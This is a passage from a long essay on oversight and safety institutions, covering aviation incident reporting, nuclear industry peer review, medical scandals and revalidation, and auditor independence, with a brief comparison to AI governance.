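People also have to trust whoever receives the reports. It helped that NASA had no power over pilots, but NASA also involved unions and other aviation groups in designing and overseeing the system, and they recommended it to their members. A 2025 request for public comments drew 640 responses. They were overwhelmingly favourable, and several praised NASA for having no part in enforcement. People who distrusted NASA may not have written, but its promise of confidentiality has held up well. Reynard knew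 of no challenge to it in the system's first 19 years.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the reports. NASA cannot repaint a taxiway or correct a chart, so it depends on the FAA, the airports and the manufacturers. They answered 108 of the 130 alerts NASA sent in the program's first quarter. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results, so NASA sends each reporter an acknowledgement and a copy of the newsletter. When reports were made on paper, it also sent two blank forms.

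## Peer review among nuclear operators, doctors and scientists, from 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed it in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors understood the danger, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

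Like TWA's pilots in 1974, the operators made a mistake that others had made before and survived. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends people from other plants to look for problems that a plant's own staff may have stopped noticing, unlike NASA's system, in which pilots report their own mistakes in confidence.

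### Why one accident threatened every company

Companies seldom volunteer to let others in their industry inspect them. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain why nuclear operators did. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, many of them ran reactors much as they ran coal-fired power stations, and their safety practices were often appalling. The accident convinced their executives that the public would not distinguish between good operators and bad ones. Another meltdown at any plant could lead to reactors being closed everywhere, so even a company that ran its own plant perfectly could lose it because of another operator's carelessness.

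In a blog post, Devanney gives a more financial explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident cost more than the plant's own insurance covered, every reactor owner had to contribute, so the companies were in effect insuring each other. But in 1979 each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than it would lose if it had to close one, so fear of a shutdown was probably the stronger motive.

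It also helped that most of these companies had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they gave up little by showing each other their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have more to lose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One difference stressed in these works is that private companies play a dominant role in AI.

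### From the plant visit to the chief executives' meeting

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO evaluated each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit.

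The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It examined operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched control-room crews deal with simulated problems. It then spent another week or two writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. The plant had to respond with a plan for fixing each problem, and the next team checked whether the plan had worked. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) adds that teams often gave the company's chief executive their more intuitive impressions in person.

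Each plant also received a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. About 40% of the grades were 1s, 40% to 50% were 2s, and 10% to 15% were 3s or 4s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. Attendance was mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The article quotes the chairman of one large utility as saying he always knew what was happening at his two reactors, but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

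Poor grades could also cost companies money. The industry's mutual insurer could read INPO's reports, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. INPO could suspend a company that ignored it, which would have made insurance hard to get, but by 2007 it had never suspended one.

INPO had no legal power over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could order a plant to shut down and carried out its own inspections. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on the plants they oversaw, but could not keep copies or use the reports as grounds for regulatory action. INPO was supposed to tell the NRC about serious problems if the company running the plant did not.

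INPO now also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes indicators that let a company compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's pressure worked slowly at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and co-owned. Austin (1988), the company's president, sent the NRC a confidential letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, that set out the history.

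In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance was declining and told the company's top executives. A year later another team graded the plant 5. Pate met the executives privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the rods that control the reactor's power. The NRC criticised the managers too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

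In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to managers about what they saw. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC, which shut the plant on 31 March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. People the company later interviewed reported video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

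Pate blamed headquarters for the problems that the company had blamed on the operators. In August 1987 he told a committee of the board that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 that autumn. When the visiting team presented its findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the committee again, and this time he asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the leaders of the NRC. Both Austin and the chief executive left that year, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new management.

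According to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for almost 15 months after INPO gave the chief executive its first 5, and stopped only when the NRC ordered it to. INPO had warned about the crews' conduct, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention sleeping operators until after the shutdown. Operators were very unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting team, but the General Electric engineers worked beside them for months.

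### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC (2002) attributed it to boric acid, which reactors of this type carry in their cooling water. The hole measured about 4 inches by 5 and was 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and only the vessel's thin stainless-steel lining held back the water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

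Signs of the corrosion went back to at least 1998. INPO visited plants about every two years, so at least one of its teams had probably been there since. The NRC did no better, and had let the company postpone the shutdown during which workers found the hole. A task force concluded that the damage was preventable and, according to the US Energy Department's *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, that the NRC, the company and the rest of the industry had all failed to follow up earlier experience with such leaks.

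INPO's confidential report on the incident was leaked to the New York Times that November. INPO had concluded that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other companies might be doing the same, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). It then had managers at every plant discuss the case, and in 2003 it began separate visits to check for this kind of leak and corrosion. The reforms were sensible, but peer review had missed a fault that had left visible evidence for years.

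### Did peer review make reactors safer?

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year (its capacity factor) and had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reports that by 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

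Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined INPO, so its members' plants cannot be compared with plants outside it. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained years of experience. Industry leaders themselves credited competition. In NEI Insight (2000), the president of the industry's lobby group told financial analysts that it was the best thing to have happened to nuclear power "in a long, long time". Many states had begun to deregulate electricity, so an idle reactor cost its owner more.

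Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the consolidation of plants into larger companies were associated with an increase of about 10% in reactors' operating performance. INPO evaluated both deregulated and regulated plants, so its evaluations can't easily explain that difference. But by the industry's figures, the average capacity factor had reached about 86% by 1999, when companies had only begun to sell their reactors, so most of the improvement had already happened, although some owners may have been preparing for competition.

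Capacity factor is also a poor measure of safety, because a company can raise it by postponing an inspection, as Davis-Besse's owner did. The declines in emergency shutdowns and radiation doses are better evidence that plants became safer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it pressed every plant to reduce both, but nobody can say how much.

### How often doctors agree about the same patient

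INPO normally sends one team to a plant at a time, so its grades don't show how often two teams would agree. At Peach Bottom, INPO and the NRC inspected separately and reached similar conclusions, but that was an extreme case. Doctors have tested more systematically how well they agree, by having two or three colleagues separately read the same patient's records and judge the quality of care.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 records, and each finds poor care in 20. They both criticise the same 10 cases and both approve of 70, so they agree on 80%. But if each had picked 20 records at random, they would still have agreed on 68% on average, because most records would have escaped both. The kappa statistic allows for this:

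κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of cases on which the doctors agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means the doctors agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

Lilford, Edwards and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-rater reliability of case-note audit*, reviewed 26 papers containing 66 such comparisons. Mean kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, depending on the kind of review. These figures may be too high if researchers who found poor agreement were less likely to publish. If each doctor criticises a fifth of the records, a kappa of 0.32 means the second doctor agrees with slightly less than half of the first one's criticisms, and a kappa of 0.70 means the second agrees with about three-quarters.

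Doctors agreed more when they used explicit criteria, and when they judged patients' outcomes rather than the quality of their care. Lilford and colleagues also found that kappa varied with how common poor care was. If the two doctors in the example had each criticised 50 records and still agreed on 80%, kappa would have been 0.6. A low kappa may therefore partly reflect how rare poor care is, so comparisons between studies need caution.

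Checklists help reviewers agree partly by telling them what to look for, but this also makes reviewers more likely to miss anything that is not on the list. INPO therefore discourages its teams from ticking boxes. This may help them catch more unusual problems, but it probably also makes INPO's grades depend more on who is on the team.

### When two committees judged the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, tested its peer review in 2014. The organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to both. Each committee decided without knowing the other's verdict. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

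If the two committees had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%. Their kappa was about 0.33, close to the bottom of the range for doctors. If one committee rejected a paper, the other had an 83% chance of rejecting it too, but if one accepted a paper, the other had only about an even chance of accepting it, so a good paper needed a fair amount of luck to be accepted.

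The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun the review. Decisions had apparently not become more arbitrary as the field grew, but the researchers calculated that they would if the conference accepted a smaller share of papers.

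Cortes and Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 experiment, returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half of the variation in individual reviewers' scores was subjective, meaning that it reflected the reviewer more than the paper. If three reviewers score independently, averaging cuts the subjective part to a third. The share of the variation in average scores that reflects the paper is then:

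0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 75%

With six reviewers it would be 86%. Adding reviewers therefore helps, though each adds less than the one before, and averaging cannot remove a mistake they all share.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Papers with higher reviewer scores had gained more citations among those rejected and later published elsewhere, but not among those accepted. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. A regulator could likewise expect a single panel to spot a terrible nuclear plant, but should seek a second opinion before trusting the panel's verdict on a borderline one.

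### Secrecy and candour

Critics object that peers go easy on each other and keep what they find from the public, a suspicion that later medical scandals strengthened. People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 did not know that the industry's own inspectors had given it their lowest grade. The regulator can also end up withholding information. GAO found about 12 occasions over two years when the NRC did not issue a public warning about a hazard because INPO had already told the industry privately. Most of the facts were available in other public documents, but GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

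INPO's defenders reply that staff will speak frankly only if their words stay private. In 1992 an American appeals court gave weight to this argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, letting the NRC withhold INPO reports from a group that wanted to publish them. Pate's letters were frank, but Philadelphia Electric was less frank with him, despite the confidentiality. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators, and agreed only after a long argument.

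Scientific journals can test directly how secrecy affects peer review. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen and colleagues at the British Medical Journal randomly chose which reviewers would have to reveal their names to the authors. Reviews by named and anonymous reviewers were about equally good, and named reviewers were no more likely to recommend publication. But 35% of those asked to give their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. In this trial, anonymity helped to recruit reviewers but did not make them noticeably more candid. This may not hold for nuclear engineers, who have more at stake when they criticise another company's plant.

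Defenders of peer review also argue that only peers can see subtle faults. This is plausible, since an experienced operator may notice a badly run shift that breaks no rule, but it does not explain the two failures. An outsider can recognise a sleeping operator, and NRC inspectors had noticed the poor management at Peach Bottom. At Davis-Besse, the peer reviewers missed the corrosion too.

INPO could keep a plant's grade out of the newspapers and still show it to the insurer and the regulator, who could act on it. At Peach Bottom, Pate spent three years warning the executives in private before he asked them to send his letter to the NRC, which would decide whether the plant could restart.

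## How medicine accepted outside checks, from the 1990s

In the early 1990s, babies who had open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary were about twice as likely to die as those who had it elsewhere in England. As at Peach Bottom, insiders had been warning of problems for years while the public knew almost nothing. The scandal did much to end a long period in which British doctors had answered mainly to each other.

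A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, a law professor, reported in 2001. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary*, 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The inquiry's experts found that the gap could not be explained by Bristol treating sicker babies. Dyer (2001), in *Bristol inquiry condemns hospital's “club culture”*, wrote that these children would probably have survived elsewhere, which is a fair reading of the total, although nobody can say which children they were.

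### What people at Bristol knew

One chapter of the inquiry's report, *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, describes the warnings in order. In 1986 a Welsh professor wrote that Bristol's heart surgery for children had a reputation as the worst in the country. Norman Halliday, the medical secretary of the group that advised the government on specialist units, did not pursue this, because the letter contained no evidence and Wales wanted a heart unit of its own. In 1992 a colleague gave him Bristol's death rates, but he did not pursue those either, because nobody had told him they showed a problem.

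Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, arrived in 1988 and noticed that operations took longer than at his previous hospital in London. The unit's own report for 1989/90 gave a death rate of 37.5% for babies, compared with 18.8% nationally. James Wisheart, the senior surgeon, attributed the difference to a few complex operations. In 1990 only 5 of 39 babies died, which was better than the national rate and reassured the surgeons. But with so few operations, each death changed the rate by 2.6 percentage points, and in 1991 it rose to 30%.

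In August 1990, Bolsin wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, that the death rate was among the highest in the country. The letter was mainly about the hospital's plan to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance treated it that way. Bolsin says Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the matter to outsiders, and counted Roylance as one. Wisheart denied that the meeting took place.

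In 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to tabulate the results for 233 children. They did not tell the surgeons because Bolsin feared losing access to the data, but this secrecy made the figures easier to dismiss. The head of the anaesthesia department would not show the figures to the surgeons because nobody had verified them. One comparison, for a common type of hole in the heart, contained an error, and Bolsin and Black withdrew it. John Farndon, the professor of surgery, advised Bolsin to check the data and share them with the surgeons. Farndon later told the BRI Inquiry that his understanding of children's heart surgery was very limited, so even he was partly an outsider.

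In April 1994 the head of anaesthesia brought Wisheart, Bolsin and another critic together for dinner and asked whether anyone had concerns. Neither critic replied. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children. That July, Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health, left a meeting at the hospital with an envelope that Bolsin had told him contained data on the deaths. He filed it without looking at the figures, but he wrote to the hospital to ask for reassurance.

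In January 1995 the surgeon Janardan Dhasmana was due to operate on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. Nine doctors met the day before to decide whether to go ahead. They agreed there was no clinical reason to stop, since Dhasmana's results for this operation on children of Joshua's age seemed acceptable. Only Bolsin opposed going ahead, on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an outside review of the unit, but did not mention it. Joshua died after the operation, and the hospital soon called in two outside specialists.

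### Why neither licences nor colleagues stopped it

The surgeons were fully qualified, and nobody required senior hospital doctors to keep their skills up to date or to tell anyone when they tried a new operation. Dhasmana stopped performing one type of operation on newborns after five had died, and went to Birmingham to learn from another surgeon. But he made that decision himself, and the licensing system made nobody else responsible for it.

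The doctors at Bristol also reviewed one another's work. They collected figures and held meetings about them. Some of these meetings took place in each other's houses, according to Gresham College's *The Bristol Scandal and its Consequences*. Their annual reports circulated within the hospital, but nobody was obliged to respond to them, according to the BRI Inquiry. Wisheart, the hospital's medical director and senior heart surgeon, drafted some of Roylance's replies to people who had raised concerns. Bolsin's colleagues kept telling him to take his figures to the surgeons whose work worried him.

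Doctors outside the hospital did no better. In 1992 a working party of the Royal College of Surgeons recommended that Bristol remain a national centre for heart surgery on babies, although a table in its own report showed that Bristol had the worst results. The BRI Inquiry concluded that nobody was monitoring quality. Halliday's group thought the College was doing it, while the College thought the group or the hospital was.

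In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, removed Wisheart and Roylance, who was also a doctor, from the medical register and restricted Dhasmana's practice. By then Bolsin had moved to Australia.

### Harold Shipman

Unlike the Bristol surgeons, who wanted their patients to live, Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients by injecting them with diamorphine. Most of his victims were elderly women. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had probably killed about 250 people since the 1970s.

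Shipman was convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions for his own drug use, but the GMC let him keep practising. Cremations required a second doctor's signature, and doctors from a neighbouring practice signed his forms for years. In March 1998 one of them, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner that Shipman's patients were dying far too often. The police found nothing wrong, and Shipman killed three more women before his arrest that September.

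All of those deaths were officially registered. Statisticians later calculated that routine monitoring might have raised an alarm in the mid-1980s. An alarm would have given someone a reason to ask why so many of Shipman's patients died suddenly in the early afternoon, around the time of his visits. It would not have proved murder, since a doctor who looks after many nursing-home residents will also have a high death rate.

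### Lay members and revalidation

In 2000 only about a quarter of the GMC's 104 members were lay people. The share rose to 40% in 2003 and to half in 2009, when appointments also replaced the elections in which doctors had chosen most members. Parliament created another body to oversee the GMC and other health regulators, with power to appeal to the courts if they treated a practitioner too leniently. A lay member cannot tell whether a surgeon has repaired a valve well, but can ask why nobody has compared the surgeon's death rate with other surgeons'. It is hard to measure whether lay members have improved the GMC's decisions, because the procedures changed at the same time.

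The Bristol inquiry also recommended that doctors periodically prove they were still competent, a process the GMC calls revalidation. The GMC planned to start this in 2005 but postponed it after the judge who led the Shipman inquiry criticised the plan as too weak. Revalidation began in December 2012.

A doctor now has an appraisal every year, usually with another doctor. She brings evidence of her training, complaints, attempts to improve her work, and any serious incidents she was involved in. At least once every five years she also brings feedback from colleagues and patients. A senior doctor called a responsible officer, often the medical director of her hospital, then tells the GMC that she should keep her licence, that the decision should wait, or that she has not taken part. Concerns about competence go through the GMC's disciplinary process instead.

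The GMC commissioned a group of universities to evaluate the scheme, and they reported in 2018 that appraisal had become nearly universal. In a survey, about four in ten doctors said their latest appraisal had led them to change their practice, behaviour or learning. But fewer than one in five of the doctors invited had responded. The survey also relied on doctors' own accounts, so it could not show whether patients did any better. Any effect on patients would have been hard to isolate, because most doctors entered the scheme within a few years and many had already been having appraisals.

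Revalidation would probably have made it easier to challenge Bristol's surgeons, if their appraisers had insisted on seeing comparative results. But the responsible officer would have been the medical director, Wisheart, who was one of those surgeons. Shipman was popular with his patients and could well have passed revalidation.

### How outsiders can judge a surgeon by his results

Goldman's advice to look at an expert's track record is of little use to a single patient, but a hospital or a regulator with hundreds of cases can follow it without understanding the surgery. Kennedy, a lawyer, could see what it meant for a death rate to be double the national rate.

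A fair comparison has to allow for how sick the patients were. Suppose two hospitals each perform 1,000 heart operations. Nationally, 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk deaths | 18 of 900 (2%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| High-risk deaths | 12 of 100 (12%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |
| All deaths | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 49 of 1,000 (4.9%) |
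| Deaths expected at national rates | 19 | 55 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1.58 | 0.89 |

Both kinds of patient would do better at Hospital B, although Hospital A looks safer. Hospital B has more deaths only because half of its patients are high-risk. Risk adjustment corrects for this by dividing a hospital's actual deaths by the number expected for its patients. Real systems estimate each patient's risk from factors such as age, kidney function and previous operations.

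The adjustment depends on records that the hospitals themselves supply. If Hospital A recorded 200 of its low-risk patients as high-risk, its expected deaths would rise from 19 to 37 and its ratio would fall to 0.81. It would then look better than Hospital B, even though no more of its patients had survived. Outsiders therefore don't need to understand surgery, but they do need someone to check the hospitals' records against the patients' notes.

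The formula also misses some risks that a surgeon can see. Suppose a frail patient has a 30% chance of dying if she has surgery, but the formula estimates 10%. Operating on her adds an average of 0.3 deaths to the surgeon's actual total but only 0.1 to his expected total. He can protect his rating by turning her away, even if surgery is her best chance.

### What happened when results became public

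New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990, and for individual surgeons a year later, after a newspaper sued. By 1992 the state's risk-adjusted death rate had fallen by 41%. Researchers later found that Massachusetts, which published no such data, had improved by about as much, so publication may not have caused New York's decline.

Pennsylvania published surgeons' results too. In a survey there in the mid-1990s, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59% of cardiologists said they had more trouble finding surgeons for them. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and his colleagues compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere. After publication began, surgeons operated on healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The comparison with other states makes this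 stronger evidence than the survey, although the two groups of states may have differed in other ways.

British surgeons may have reacted differently from American ones. The Guardian obtained individual heart surgeons' death rates in 2005 under the new freedom of information law, and the health service published results for surgeons in several specialties from 2013. A study of about 25,000 bypass patients in north-west England found that deaths fell from 2.4% to 1.8% between 1997 and 2005, as publication approached and then began, while surgeons took on more high-risk patients. Surgeons might still have turned away some patients whose risk the formula missed. But most British surgeons worked for salaries in public hospitals and had less to lose from a poor ranking than American surgeons, who competed for referrals.

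Regulators can also look at results without publishing each surgeon's rating. In 1992 Halliday had the figures on children's heart surgery in Bristol, but no system for interpreting them. When families complained about the surgery again in the 2010s, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects English hospitals, compared the hospital's survival rates with those of every other centre in Britain and Ireland. A panel of clinicians also read the case notes (CQC, 2016).

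### How hospitals copied aviation

Death rates can show that something is wrong, but not why. To find the causes, hospitals looked to aviation. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, and urged hospitals to collect reports of errors and near misses. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains that such reports are useful because many near misses usually come before a serious accident and have the same causes, and because the people who were there can describe details that everyone would otherwise soon forget.

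In Britain, the Bristol inquiry also recommended confidential reporting, with immunity from discipline for staff who reported a serious event within 48 hours. England and Wales opened a national database in 2003, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year.

As in aviation, a high number of reports may only mean that staff are candid. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found no link between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates.

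### How much harm the reports missed

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, who left hospital in October 2008. It found 293 cases in which treatment had harmed a patient, though not always through error. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), it then asked the 189 hospitals involved whether their incident reporting systems had recorded these events.

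The systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%, including only 2 of the 18 worst, in which the patient died or suffered permanent disability. Administrators thought staff had not considered most of the missing events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake. Staff reported every patient who fell but only 1 of 17 catheter problems. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reports and changed a policy or practice because of 5. The true share captured may have been a little higher, since two years had passed and some hospitals may have missed or withheld some reports.

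*Incident reporting systems* cites a Canadian comparison with a similar result, in which reports had picked up 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts. Reporting was even lower in American states that required hospitals to report serious harm. According to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, about 12% of harmful events nationally met a state's criteria for reporting, but hospitals reported only 1%.

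The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) counted events that hospitals had found in any way, including by reviewing records, so its results cannot be compared directly with the 14%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events, hospitals missed 49% and captured 94, or 35%. It was unclear whether they had captured the rest. Among 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

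There is little evidence that all this reporting has made hospitals much safer. *Incident reporting systems* describes some local successes, including one in an intensive care unit. But *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* says the effect on practice is often minor, and the *SAFE Loop* paper cites a finding that preventable harm occurred in 7% of stays at 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Some kinds of harm, such as hospital infections, became less common, but hospitals used checklists and systematic counts as well as reports to reduce them.

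England has since rebuilt its system. In 2023 it stopped requiring a full investigation of every serious incident and let hospitals study fewer of them in more depth. In 2024 it replaced the old national database with a new one, Learn from Patient Safety Events. It had also set up a national investigator, modelled on the one for air accidents, that can promise to keep witnesses' statements confidential. But Penny Dash's review for the government, published in July 2025, found that years of effort on patient safety had brought relatively small improvements, and that too many bodies were making too many recommendations. She proposed moving the investigator into the CQC, the care regulator, whereas Congress had made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975.

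### Why the copy worked less well

According to a blog post from the Society of Hospital Medicine, the uncritical embrace of incident reporting was the one lesson from aviation that proved wrong for medicine. The post points out that nobody needs a reporting system to learn about a plane crash. In a hospital, harm can look like the illness that brought the patient in, so staff may not notice anything to report. To find such harm, someone has to read a sample of patients' records, much as airlines search their flight recordings.

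Hospitals also collected far more reports than they could study. England's old database received about sixteen times as many a year as NASA does, and national experts individually reviewed only those that described severe harm or death. One study cited in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* found that only 3% of reports ended with a written recommendation for preventing a repeat. *Incident reporting and patient safety* argues that analyzing a few incidents thoroughly is probably worth more than looking quickly at many, and England's 2023 change follows the same logic.

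Fear kept staff from making other reports. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies and found that fear of the consequences was the barrier that came up most often. That fear can be reasonable. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake immediately. The hospital dismissed her, the state nursing board revoked her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. NASA's system wouldn't have protected a pilot after a fatal accident either, but it lets pilots report thousands of lesser mistakes to people who don't employ them. A nurse's report usually goes to her own hospital, whose managers decide whether to promote her and may be responsible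 for the problem.

Some researchers nevertheless want reporting to become more local. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an article's argument that national systems are swamped and that reports are more useful to the people who do the work. Those people know what a report means, and they can fix a confusing handover between shifts. But the next hospital will not hear about it, and a ward has no power over many of the causes. For example, a nurse who reports understaffing is usually writing to someone who cannot hire more nurses.

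Vaught had typed "VE" into the cabinet, looking for the sedative Versed. When it did not appear, she used an override and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. An airport can repaint a taxiway after an alert from NASA, but no ward manager could redesign that cabinet. Hospitals have done better where somebody had the power to make such a change. Concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart, and staff had sometimes mistaken it for the harmless salt solution used to dilute drugs. In 2002 England's new patient safety agency told every hospital to remove the concentrate from ordinary wards.

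## Auditors and inspectors who depend on the firms they check, from 2001

Inspectors of English hospitals work for a public body, so a hospital cannot replace them with more lenient ones. A company's auditor has less freedom, because the company pays the auditor and may hire someone else if the auditor objects to its accounts. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't pay its regulator's staff, but they may need the manufacturer's engineers to explain how the aircraft works. Changing who pays the checker can remove an auditor's financial dependence, but not a regulator's dependence on the manufacturer's knowledge.

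### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting and tax advice. In the 1990s Andersen had also run Enron's internal audits, so it was partly checking its own work.

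In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. An email about the meeting described Enron's deals as aggressive and mentioned that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, had objected to Enron's accounting for some partnerships. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the audit. Although Bass had known enough to object, Andersen later said that Enron had withheld information.

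The large accounting firms also reviewed each other's quality controls. Deloitte's review of Andersen, released a month after Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its clients and staff.

### An inspector for auditors

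In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, internal audits and several other services. The act also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of directors independent of management, but the company still chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea.

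The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. Its funding comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so an accounting firm cannot put pressure on it by taking its business elsewhere. Every year, inspectors review a selection of audits by each of the largest firms.

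Firms are supposed to get little warning of which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired a former PCAOB employee and obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections, which let its staff revise the files beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this.

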